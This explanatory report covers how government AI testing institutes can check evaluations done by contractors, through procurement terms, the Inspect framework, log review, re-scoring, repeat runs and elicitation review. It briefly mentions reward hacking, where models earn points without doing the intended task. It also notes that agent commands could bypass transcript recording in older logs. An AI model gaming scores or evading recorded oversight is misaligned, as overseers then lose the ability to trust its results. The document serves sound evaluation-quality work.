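# How government AI institutes can check evaluations done by contractors: shared tools, logs, repeat runs and elicitation review

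## What governments contract out, and what there is to check

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models for abilities relevant to national security, such as helping a user break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. These institutes do some of the testing themselves and pay outside organisations to do the rest. A contractor may write the test questions, run the trials, mark the answers or manage a fund that pays others to do so. An institute that reports a contractor's result to ministers or the model's developer puts its own authority behind that result, so it needs grounds to trust it. Institutes have published little about how they check contractors' results.

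The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs its contracts. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025, according to a note in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. One reason UK AISI has given for state bodies to evaluate models is the expertise they can bring to judging national security risks.

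Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST). The new name follows a White House directive of 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026). Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The centre's tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its earlier assessments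 still carry the name CAISI, and its known contracts with evaluators predate the change.

The comparable body in the European Union is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand information and, where necessary, access to a model, whereas the American centre depends on developers' goodwill. The AI Office's staff is small for the task, with 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

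### The parts of an evaluation

In a hypothetical case, an institute hires a contractor to measure how well a new model can break into computers, and the contractor reports that the model solved 60% of 200 tasks.

Each of the 200 tasks is called an item. In this example, an item is a small simulated network with a security weakness and a secret string of characters on one of its machines. (The term in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, is "sample".) To let the model act, the contractor wraps it in a scaffold, which consists of written instructions, a command line, and a control loop that returns the result of each command to the model. The loop stops when the model submits an answer or reaches 100 steps. A scorer then determines whether the attempt succeeded. Here the scorer is a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the secret one. In other evaluations,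 it is a second language model or a human expert with a marking guide.

A run is one attempt at one item. The contractor made one run for each of the 200 items, and 120 succeeded. The log file records the settings, the inputs, everything the model wrote, every command it issued, the scores and any errors. A transcript is the part of the log that shows a single run step by step.

The reported 60% therefore depends on these particular items, this scaffold and this scorer as well as on the model. Changing any of those three can change the figure even if the model stays the same.

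### What institutes buy

Procurement notices are the main public evidence of what institutes buy. They describe four kinds of work: building tests, running them, grading the answers, and managing the purchase of tests from others. A single contract often covers more than one of these.

Building evaluations is the best-documented kind of contracted work. In July 2024 DSIT awarded the professional services firm Deloitte £400,000 to develop automated benchmarks covering "the full range" of relevant chemical and biological capabilities, according to its award notice, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). NIST made a similar arrangement in the United States a year later. Its notice to prospective bidders, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), invited firms to supply or develop resources for such assessments as the need arose. NIST's award notice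 of the same title (2025) lists five firms: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements have a ceiling of $3 million, but agreements of this type only set the terms for later orders. *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, from Federal Compass' commercial digest of federal contract data, shows a single order, to SecureBio for $331,800 in October 2025.

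The European Commission went further and put nearly the whole evaluation process out to tender. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, with a combined value of €9.08 million according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. Five lots each cover one family of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks such as bias. Contractors on these lots model the risks with the AI Office, set thresholds, build evaluation tools "private to the Commission", fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and carry out more complex studies on demand. The sixth lot pays for software and cloud support to test models as agents, and is worth €1.08 million according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a guide for prospective bidders. Keeping the tests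 private stops developers from training on the questions, but it also leaves the Commission to find any mistakes without help from outside researchers.

Fewer notices show contractors running evaluations, and the clearest cases involve people as well as models. A human uplift study measures how much a model helps someone do a task that they could not otherwise do. Imperial College Projects agreed to develop such a trial "in close iteration with AISI" and to run it, for £210,281. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes the trial, in which people with varying expertise in biology attempt a laboratory task with help from internet search, a language model or a human expert. In August 2025 DSIT awarded Prolific, which recruits people for online research, £5 million to supply participants and a platform for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people (DSIT, 2025).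 *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) includes assessments of frontier models among the work that the research organisation FAR.AI and its partners would do over three years.

Early in 2026 NIST also asked which companies could host open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for CAISI's tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* quotes NIST as saying that CAISI needed this hosting to carry out the evaluations assigned to it. CDO Magazine reported that vendors would have to ensure "validated and accurate inference" (inference is the computing of a model's outputs) and keep none of the data. Accurate inference matters because a faulty installation can make a model look weaker than it is. The ban on keeping data protects sensitive questions, but it also means that the host could not later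 supply a second copy of the outputs to compare with the institute's log.

The clearest example of contracted-out grading is a second Deloitte contract, worth £950,000 and signed in February 2025. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) requires the supplier to write questions and marking rubrics, provide expert human baselines (the scores that specialists get on the same questions) and provide expert grading. About 9% of the work, the laboratory studies, was likely to go to a subcontractor. The original call for bids, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), also lists calibration of automated graders, which in practice means comparing their marks with those of experts. If one firm writes the questions, supplies the experts and helps to calibrate the automated graders, the same misunderstanding can affect all three.

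An institute is furthest removed from its tests when it contracts out their administration. DSIT (2025) awarded Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025, with the stated purpose of "massively increas[ing] the number of evaluations in our suite". Under such an arrangement, the people who write a test may have no direct contract with the institute, so its right to inspect their work depends on the administrator's agreements with them. DSIT published the award notice in October 2025, six months after the contract ended.

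Two cyber contracts are harder to classify because neither notice makes clear whether the contractor builds tests, runs them or does both. In January 2024, DSIT awarded Pattern Labs, an AI security company, £195,434 for "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work", without a competition (DSIT, 2024). In April it raised the value to £293,151 and set the end date at 25 April. The larger contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, on 1 July 2025. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) reports an initial estimate of £2.5 million, a total value of £5 million and 18 bidders, but describes the work only as "high quality research and evaluations".

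Institutes that contract out evaluations can still do their own testing. NIST, for example, describes its own cyber team as developing, running and interpreting evaluations. An institute would draw on that in-house skill to check someone else's work.

Even competent contractors need checking, because the pool of specialist evaluators is small and its members work for both governments and AI companies. SecureBio (2026) announced its share of the EU contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after the American one, and plans to bring its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework. In its review of 2025, SecureBio also reported licensing evaluations to several frontier AI companies and carrying out prerelease assessments with them. None of this shows bias, but it does mean that a contractor may have commercial ties to the developers whose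 models it helps governments judge. A flaw in one widely used test could also affect several governments' evaluations at once, and their matching results would then look like independent confirmation.

### What the contracts say about checking

None of the notices described above contains a term entitling the institute to full logs, individual transcripts or repeat runs. The closest term is the European requirement for a reference procedure and reporting template, which would standardise what contractors report but would not necessarily give the AI Office the underlying records. DSIT also promised Deloitte "detailed guidance" for each deliverable in the £950,000 contract, and that guidance could well include a file format or logging standard.

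The absence of such terms from the notices is weak evidence that the institutes lack these rights, because a notice only summarises a contract. DSIT placed the full list of deliverables for its chemistry and biology tender in an electronic procurement portal, and NIST attached a request for quotation and four amendments to its notice. Rights to data and records would normally appear in documents like these. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the notices whether an institute may demand the evidence behind a figure it has paid for.

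One notice does concern review. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) paid SaferAI, a Paris-based organisation that also belongs to FAR.AI's European consortium, £63,543 for a "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies". Here the contractor reviewed the institute's general methods. The notice is evidence that UK AISI will pay for outside criticism, but it contains no information about how the institute reviews contractors' results.

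### Six kinds of check

An institute that receives the report of 60% can do six different things with it.

The institute can read the contractor's report. A careful reader might notice that the contractor started with 220 tasks and dropped 20 after the model's runs crashed, or that the report omits the step limit. This check takes little effort and should come first, but it covers only what the contractor chose to write down.

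Re-scoring means applying a scorer again to the recorded outputs, without querying the model. If the contractor's code rejected ten correct answers because the model put a full stop after the secret string, a corrected scorer would raise the number of correct answers from 120 to 130, and the result from 60% to 65%. If people marked the answers, a second group of experts can mark the same answers without seeing the first group's marks.

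Reviewers can read transcripts to see how the model got its answers. They might find that in 14 of the successful runs the model didn't have to break into anything, because the contractor had left the secret string in a file that anyone could open. Re-scoring would pass all 14, since the string is correct. Without them, the model would have solved 106 tasks, or 53%.

To repeat a run, the institute gives the same model the same items again, with the same scaffold, settings and scorer. A language model's answers usually vary between attempts, so a second run might give 57% or 63% instead of 60%. A result of 35% would suggest a setting missing from the report, a different version of the model or an error in the original figures. Repeating the run can miss the faulty scorer and the exposed file, because both would still affect the score and the institute might get 60% again.

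The institute can instead measure the same ability with a different test. If the model solves 60% of the contractor's tasks but 30% of a separate set of comparable difficulty, the contractor's tasks may have appeared in the model's training data, or may reward some narrow skill. This is the only one of the six checks that uses tasks other than the contractor's. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a difference in scores does not show which test is flawed.

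Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do by using better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and larger budgets. An elicitation review checks whether the contractor did enough of this to support the claim in the report. If 20 of the failed runs were making progress when they hit the 100-step limit, and would have succeeded with 300 steps, the model could have solved 140 tasks, or 70%. The review involves changing the set-up to see whether the figure rises, unlike a repeat run, which uses the same set-up to check whether the figure can be reproduced.

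Which of these an institute needs depends on what it bought.

| Work contracted out | What can go wrong | Checks that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Exposed answers, ambiguous tasks, faulty scoring code, items already in training data | Reading transcripts, re-scoring, a different test |
| Running tests | Wrong settings, crashed or missing runs, a weak scaffold, a tight budget | Repeating runs, reading transcripts, elicitation review |
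| Grading | Markers who misread the rubric or disagree with one another | Re-scoring by other markers |
| Administering a fund | Uneven standards among many authors, poor records | Reading reports, then the other checks on a sample of the tests |

Studies with human participants don't fit this scheme well. An institute can repeat an automated test for the price of the computing. DSIT's contract with Prolific is based on an average of 200 participants per uplift study, each taking part for about four hours, so repeating one study would take some 800 hours of people's time. An institute has more to gain from being involved in designing such a study, as in the Imperial College trial, than from repeating it.

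### The argument for vouching

To vouch for a result is to present it in one's own name as sound. The case that an institute can do this for a contractor's result rests on six premises:

1. The institute can operate the test itself.
2. The log is complete and authentic.
3. The score means what it says.
4. The result recurs.
5. The contractor elicited the model well.
6. The institute had time to check all this.

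The premises support one another to different degrees. If the first fails, the institute cannot repeat runs or try a better scaffold, and must rely on the contractor's records. If the second fails, re-scoring and transcript reading become unreliable because both depend on the log's contents, though an institute that can operate the test may partly compensate by generating its own records. The third and fourth are independent of each other, since a result can recur perfectly and still mean something other than its label, as the exposed file shows.

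How much the fifth premise matters depends on the claim. The claim that a model can solve at least 106 of these tasks holds even if elicitation was poor, since better prompting would only add to the number, but the claim that it cannot solve the rest is no longer supported. Judgements that a model is safe to release tend to rely on claims about what it cannot do, so elicitation matters more to an institute than to someone ranking models.

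The sixth premise is about the institute rather than the result. The first five could all be true of a contractor's work, but an institute with a few days to review it might have no good grounds for saying so.

An institute should check a contractor's work even if it chose the contractor carefully. DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks and price 20% when it chose Rethink Priorities UK, but bidders earn such marks before they produce any results, and competent people make mistakes like those in the invented example. More importantly, an institute doesn't have to establish every premise before it can vouch for anything. If it has established only the first four, it can still stand behind the corrected figure as a record of what the model did under stated conditions, and decline to say anything about the limits of the model's ability.

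## A common evaluation framework: Inspect and the rules for submitted tests

An institute can run a contractor's test itself only if its staff can read the code and get it to work. This can be hard because evaluators have often built each test in their own way. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, the announcement of a standard extension for cyber tests, describes teams rewriting extensive set-up code for every new benchmark, which slows the work and makes the results less reliable. A common framework removes much of this work by giving every test the same structure. UK AISI released its framework, Inspect, in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, whose founders include Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire.

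### How Inspect divides an evaluation

UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation splits an evaluation into three main parts. The dataset is a table of items, each with an input for the model and a target, which is the correct answer or guidance for marking. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. It can be a single question or an agent that works over many turns, so it includes any scaffold. The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by matching text or by asking a language model to judge.

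Tests of agents also need tools and a sandbox. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a command line or a web search. The sandbox is an isolated environment in which the commands run. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox, sends in each command the model issues, and passes the output back.

The documentation includes a complete cyber test in about 20 lines of code. The test loads a file of challenges, tells the model to explore a system and find a hidden string, gives it a command line and a to-do list, and allows three submissions. A run passes if the string appears in the submitted answer.

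Because every Inspect evaluation has these parts, a reviewer knows where to find an unfamiliar test's scoring rule, instructions to the model and limits. The reviewer can also replace one part without changing the others, for example by running the same items with a better scaffold. The model is set by an option in the command that starts the evaluation, so testing a different model requires no change to the code.

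### From the contractor's code to the institute's machines

Suppose the contractor in the earlier example delivers its 200 cyber tasks as an Inspect evaluation. The institute receives a file of items with their secret strings, the definitions of the simulated networks, and the code for the scaffold and scorer.

A reviewer would start by reading the code, which may contain settings that the contractor's report left out. If the code allows three submissions per run, as in the documentation's example, a score of 60% would mean that the model solved 60% of the tasks within three guesses. It might have solved fewer on its first guess. The scoring rule is also in the code. Inspect's built-in text matcher accepts any answer that contains the secret string, so a stray full stop wouldn't make a correct answer fail, but a model could also pass by submitting a long list of every string it had found.

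Reading the contractor's code before running it also helps protect the institute's systems. The sandbox confines the model's commands, but the contractor's solver and scorer run outside it, alongside Inspect, where faulty or malicious code could reach the institute's files and passwords. Log files used to carry a similar risk because Inspect could load code files named in a log when someone re-scored it. Two releases in late October 2026 stopped this, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026).

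The reviewer then has to recreate the contractor's software. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to number each version of a test. It also advises them to record the model version, the provider and the commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of the software. Without these details, an institute might run a different test under the same name.

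Next, the institute connects the model, either through one of the more than 20 providers that Inspect supports or on its own hardware. Hosts can differ, for instance in numerical precision, so the International Network suggests comparing early results with scores from the developer or other evaluators and looking into any large gap.

Finally, the reviewer tries a few items, looks at them in Inspect's log viewer, and starts the full evaluation once they run without faults. The institute can then repeat the contractor's runs or change the scaffold without the contractor's help.

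The International Network's guidance is advice to outside evaluators, not an account of how any institute reviews contractors. This procedure also suits only some contracted work. For example, Inspect can store answers that a human expert has marked, but it cannot reproduce the expert's judgement.

### UK AISI's rules for submitted tests

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, has the clearest public rules for accepting someone else's test. It sets out what a developer must provide before UK AISI will add a test to its suite for autonomous systems, meaning models that act as agents. Some rules are conditions of acceptance and others are only recommendations.

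| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Inspect, with files arranged as in UK AISI's template | Inspect's basic agent, unless a custom one would clearly improve performance |
| Scoring | Fully automatic | A pass-or-fail main score; AI graders only for comparing an answer with a known correct one |
| Evidence that the test works | A log of a model or person completing at least one item, or one per category; a trial on a leading model, with a manual check of the logs for faults | An automatic test that takes one item from start to finish |
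| Code | A pass in UK AISI's automated checks; tests for any custom tools and scorers | Few additional software packages, all at fixed versions; no manual set-up |
| Records | A description of the test, maintenance notes and structured metadata | Actions and decisions that are easy to follow in the logs |
| Content | No encouragement to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world | Advice from an expert in the field; a focus on one capability; enough difficulty to last 12 to 24 months |

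The developer works in a private copy of UK AISI's template and runs the automated checks until they all pass. The developer then invites a reviewer from the institute to the copy. If the reviewer approves the code, UK AISI adds the test to its private collection and takes over its maintenance.

These rules do much to ensure that the institute can run a test. Because scoring must be automatic, the institute can also re-score the answers without hiring experts, but this requirement excludes work like the expert grading in DSIT's £950,000 contract with Deloitte. The document doesn't mention contracts, so it is unclear whether DSIT's contractors had to follow the standard.

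The rules require less evidence that a test measures what it should. The hypothetical cyber test would need only one solved item if all 200 tasks belonged to a single category. The trial on a leading model should expose broken tools, but if a simulated network lacked its intended weakness, the log would look much like one from a task that was too hard. The rules also don't require a check for an exposed secret string. A human reviewer might notice such faults, but the standard doesn't say what reviewers look for or whether they run the whole test.

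Two of the recommendations are important enough for checking evaluations that an institute could reasonably make them contract conditions. The first is to pin software versions, because otherwise a test can change after delivery. The standard uses the word "must" for this rule but lists it among its recommendations. The second is to make actions easy to follow in the logs, because otherwise a reviewer may be unable to tell how the model reached its answers.

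It is unclear whether UK AISI still applies the standard. The page is undated and uses the institute's name from before February 2025, but it has no notice of withdrawal. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, date the standard to 2024 and say they were following it in July 2025.

### Checks on the public collection

Abbas and colleagues were then maintaining Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for Inspect that began as a joint project of UK AISI, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Most of its tests are new implementations of published benchmarks, so maintainers could compare results with the originals, which is rarely possible for a contractor's new test. They ran leading models on part of each benchmark and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%.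 Differences were fairly common, often because the benchmark's creators had not published settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

To save money, contributors often ran only 10–20% of a benchmark, or as much as $100 would pay for. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare faults. The noise can exceed the tolerance. If a model's true score is 60%, a perfectly faithful copy of the benchmark, run on a random 40 of 200 items, would differ from that score by more than five percentage points about 40% of the time.

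Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* later asked more of contributors. They had to report on whether the test's name, data and scoring were valid, and analyze transcripts from each model tested, which they could limit to a random 100. A human maintainer then reviewed the code. On paper, this process checked what a test measured more thoroughly than UK AISI's standard required, though contributors could use AI agents to write the reports.

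The maintainers gave up this approach on 8 May 2026. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the collection had passed 120 evaluations and checking every submission thoroughly created too much friction. Authors now keep new tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register. The *Technical Contribution Guide* describes the old code standards as "no longer enforced here", though authors can still use them to review their own work.

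The register's automated checks confirm that an entry is complete, points to an exact version of a public repository and doesn't duplicate another entry. Anthropic's model Claude then reviews the code. According to Inspect Evals, Claude checks that the test has a dataset and a scorer, that its description is accurate, and that the code doesn't do things like steal passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude's objections. These checks don't establish that the test's answers are correct or that its items can be solved, so an institute can infer little about the quality of a contractor's test from the fact that it is registered.

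Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* summarises feedback that six UK AISI staff and two CAISI staff gave on request in September 2025. Despite the older checks, these users did not fully trust the implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves. Some faults made a test crash. Others, such as badly configured tools or undetected reward hacking, in which a model earns points without doing the intended task, distorted scores without warning. Changing a scorer or a scaffold often meant editing the source code, so the parts were less separate in practice than in the design. Arcadia Impact reported these problems while asking for money to fix them, which gave it a reason to stress them, but it was also describing defects in its own product.

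UK AISI contracted Arcadia Impact to manage the collection from January 2025. By September 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London non-profit, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). Generality Labs accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance, and asks everyone else to report faults by uploading logs that demonstrate them.

### Who uses Inspect

A common framework is more useful for checking evaluations when contractors already know it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, decided to abandon its own framework after using Inspect for three months. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it wrote that moving its tests into a partner's framework had been "quite painful" in earlier collaborations, and that it hoped Inspect would become the default for sharing tests. Apollo expected to lose some control over design decisions. It also expected that if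 it moved its old tests to Inspect, it would spend weeks doing so and find new bugs.

In January 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, announced that it was moving to Inspect from Vivaria, the framework it had used since 2023. It has built a platform called Hawk on top of Inspect. METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes the platform as a way to run Inspect evaluations at scale on cloud computers. METR runs slightly modified copies of Inspect in its own deployments, so two organisations that both use Inspect may be running different code.

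Governments also use Inspect. UK AISI says it helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt the sandboxing tools, and UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that other government institutions, which it does not name, have adopted both Inspect and those tools. A UK AISI employee quoted by Arcadia Impact says CAISI also based its version of Cybench, a set of cyber challenges, on the copy in Inspect Evals. None of these accounts describes an institute using Inspect to check a contractor's result.

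The International Network's guidance recommends using an established framework and mentions both Inspect and Moonshot, a framework from Singapore, without favouring either. An institute could accept work in both, but its reviewers would then have to know two systems, and the contractor's choice of framework might determine which reviewers could check the work.

Running someone else's test also takes more than a framework. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, which UK AISI published on 18 June 2026, divides the necessary infrastructure into five layers:

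- Evaluate is the testing framework itself.
- Isolate covers containment, with stronger barriers for riskier work.
- Connect manages and audits calls to the companies that supply models.
- Run provides researchers with machines, data and computing power.
- Scale supplies enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

A small institute with only the first layer could read a contractor's cyber test but might have nowhere safe to run it. The playbook and the open-source code it links to make the other layers cheaper to build, but the institute still has to pay for staff and computing.

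### Errors that the contractor and reviewer share

According to the International Network, common tools make results easier to check because they reduce errors from one-off code and make it easier for others to replicate a result. However, common tools also expose the contractor and the reviewer to the same bugs.

Inspect's release notes describe bugs that could distort results. Until the release of 6 October 2026, two of its standard scorers gave full marks whenever tidying up the text left the correct answer blank. Repeating the test with the same version would have produced the same inflated score. That release also fixed a bug in how Inspect ran models through software from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When requests for different models or settings arrived together, Inspect could answer all of them using the model and settings of the first, so a contractor could have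 credited one model with another's answers. A blank option in a multiple-choice question could also shift the letters of the answers until 31 October, when Inspect began rejecting such questions.

Updates can also make results differ even when nobody has made a mistake. A release of 9 October changed the order in which some tests present text and images to a model, and UK AISI warned that those tests' baseline scores might shift. There were 11 releases between 6 and 31 October, so a reviewer who installs the latest version may soon be using a different one from the contractor.

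An institute can address this by repeating the test with the contractor's version first and then with the current one. The first run shows whether the result recurs, and a clear difference in the second suggests that the change in framework version affected the result. For scoring bugs, the institute only needs to re-score the recorded answers with the newer version. Because the release notes are public, a reviewer can look up every known bug in the contractor's version. A contractor's private framework might contain just as many bugs and would have fewer users to find them.

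Neither step finds a bug that nobody has noticed yet. For the most important results, an institute could commission a second implementation of the same items in a different framework, preferably from people who haven't seen the first version's code. METR did something close to this when it changed frameworks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models' time horizons on the same tasks in Vivaria and Inspect. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78, but the margins of error were wide and the differences overall were small. A more sensitive comparison of scores task by task found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria.

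This is reassuring about Inspect, since a serious bug in either framework would probably have produced larger differences. But METR thinks the two models were reacting to differences in scaffold, including the prompts, so the comparison did not isolate the framework. An institute would also normally have to pay for a second system, whereas METR already had both.

### Unsuitable scaffolds and badly designed tests

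METR's finding is also relevant to UK AISI's recommendation that developers use Inspect's basic agent by default. A standard scaffold makes tests easier to review and compare, but it may work poorly for some models. An online critique, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that METR underrated models by testing them in Inspect instead of in Claude Code or Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two products with two other scaffolds, but METR originally gave each model the same allowance of text in every scaffold and notes that the commercial products might need more.

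Inspect can run Claude Code and Codex as agents within an evaluation, so an institute can require the framework without requiring its basic agent. The critique is therefore wrong to treat Inspect as a scaffold. Reviewers should judge whether a contractor chose a good enough scaffold as part of the elicitation review.

Running identical code also reproduces any faults in a test's design. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong describes three kinds of fault in published benchmarks: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and graders that reject correct answers, such as "4.00" where the key has "4". Abbas and colleagues warn that shared collections can spread such faults. For example, if UK AISI and CAISI both start from the public copy of Cybench, they inherit the same faults.

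Reading every item to find such faults takes a lot of work, so Truong and colleagues developed three statistics that flag suspicious items for experts to review. If all the items in a test measure a single ability, as the statistics assume, an item whose results don't fit the general pattern may be faulty. An institute with item-by-item results from enough models could try these statistics on a contractor's test and have its experts review the flagged items first.

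## Evaluation logs: what a full record contains and whether it can be trusted

An institute can run a contractor's code to see what the test does, but it needs the logs to find out what happened in the contractor's own 200 runs. Reviewers can use the logs to correct a faulty score, look for missing runs and recover the settings, usually without querying the model again. But the contractor produces the logs as well as the result, so reviewers have to ask whether anything is missing and, separately, whether the contents are genuine.

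### What evaluators should keep

The International Network's best-practice document of July 2026 recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's inputs, its outputs and its interactions with its environment. If a language model marks the answers, they should keep that model's logs too. They should also record the tested model's version, provider and commit hash, along with settings such as prompt templates and scoring rules. They should label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Without these labels, a reviewer who finds three logs of the same evaluation can't tell whether two came from debugging or development, or whether the contractor ran the final test three times and reported the best result.

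The International Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks that CAISI released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the draft as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft also advises evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure and to report the uncertainty in their scores. The Network's document still cited the guidance as an initial public draft in July.

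The International Network's rules cover only part of what institutes buy. They apply to outside evaluators running existing automated tests, and exclude building new tests, human uplift studies and assessments that need expert judgement. They also exclude tests of agents, although many of the practices apply to those too, according to the document. Under the rules, evaluators should keep their logs but don't have to give them to clients, so an institute that wants the logs needs a contract that specifies what the contractor must deliver, in what format and by when.

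### Inside an Inspect log

Inspect writes a log for every evaluation, including those that fail partway. Each main part of the log, as described in Inspect's *Log Files*, lets a reviewer check something different about the hypothetical cyber test.

| Part of the log | What it contains | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Status and error | Whether the evaluation finished, and details of any failure | Whether the 60% comes from a completed evaluation |
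| Specification | The task, the model, the time of creation and other top-level details | Whether the contractor tested the right model with the right test |
| Plan | The solvers and the settings for generating text | Whether the scaffold and settings match the report |
| Results | The overall scores | Whether the reported figure matches the log |
| Usage | The number of tokens (the units in which developers measure text) that went in and out | Whether usage is plausible and agrees with the bill |
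| Samples | Each item's input, target, output and score | Whether all 200 items are present and 120 of them passed |
| Events | The steps within each run, including model calls and tool calls | How the model reached its answer |

A reviewer should also check the log for changes made during the evaluation. Someone can change settings such as a time limit while an evaluation is running, and Inspect stores these changes separately from the launch settings. A reviewer who reads only the launch settings could miss, for example, that half the runs had twice as much time as the others.

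The events show each model call in Inspect's own format. Inspect can also store a call's raw form, which is the exact request it sent and the exact response it received. To save storage, it does this by default only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. That is enough to confirm that the right settings reached the model at the start, but not to check the later steps of a long run. A contract can require the contractor to turn on `--log-model-api`, which stores the raw form of every call.

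Faults in Inspect are one reason to want this second copy. According to UK AISI's changelog, until 25 October 2026 a logged input or output could change if an agent later edited the message, so a reviewer might have read something other than what the model received. Another fix, released on 28 October, stopped agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. Logs made with older versions may therefore be missing commands that the model issued.

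Contractors can also leave data out of a log without meaning to hide anything. They can turn off image storage, or omit the events when they recover the log of a crashed evaluation. A contract that asks only for "the log" would allow both.

### What the contractor cannot record

Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers don't always return it in readable form, so some of this evidence never reaches the contractor. UK AISI's changelog mentions encrypted reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, summaries of reasoning from Claude models, and reasoning from Google's Gemini that arrived through one service as a signature with no readable text. In such cases the log still shows what the model did, but a reviewer has less evidence of why. An institute with its own agreement with the developer may be better placed than the contractor to ask for the full text.

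The log is also limited evidence of which model answered. It contains the model name that the contractor requested, but a developer can change which model a name refers to. For example, according to the changelog, DeepSeek's retired name "deepseek-v4-flash" now leads to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, so anyone who repeats an old evaluation under that name will test a different model. Some providers can also send a request to a second model if the first refuses it.

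*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that adversarial testing cannot verify whether the model behind a service is the expected checkpoint (a particular saved version of the model's parameters). The institute can instead ask the developer which version answered particular requests. Since 6 October 2026, Inspect has stored the provider's ID for each request, even when it doesn't store the raw call, so the institute can tell the developer which requests to look up.

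### Re-scoring the example evaluation

Re-scoring is often the cheapest check of substance, since it needs only the log and the scorer. To correct the scoring code that rejected answers ending in a full stop, reviewers could proceed as follows:

1. Make a copy of the log and work only on the copy.
2. Check that the evaluation finished and that the log contains 200 different items.
3. Apply the contractor's scorer, unchanged, to the recorded answers. It should again pass 120. Any other number means that the log, the scorer or the report is not the version the contractor used.
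4. Correct the scorer and apply it to the same answers. It now passes 130, or 65%.
5. List every item whose score changed. There should be ten, all changing from fail to pass, and a reviewer should read each one. If an eleventh item has gone from pass to fail, the correction has introduced a new mistake.
6. Save the new scores in a separate file, with a note of which scorer produced them.

Without the third step, which is easy to skip, reviewers can't tell how much of the change came from their correction. Good labelling helps with the last step. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents another evaluation framework, describes storing a model's outputs once, re-scoring them in different ways and giving each scoring set-up its own fingerprint so that nobody confuses the resulting figures.

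An institute can also re-score the transcripts to answer questions that the contractor didn't ask. If the test allowed three submissions per run, the transcripts show which one succeeded. If 12 of the original 120 successes came on the second or third submission, counting only first submissions would lower the score from 60% to 54%.

Re-scoring from logs has limits. Some scorers check the sandbox at the end of a run, for instance to see whether the model changed a file, and the log may not contain enough to repeat that check once the sandbox is gone. If a language model acted as the judge, re-scoring means querying it again, and its scores may vary. Reviewers then need the original judge logs to tell whether a different score reflects a better rubric or only chance.

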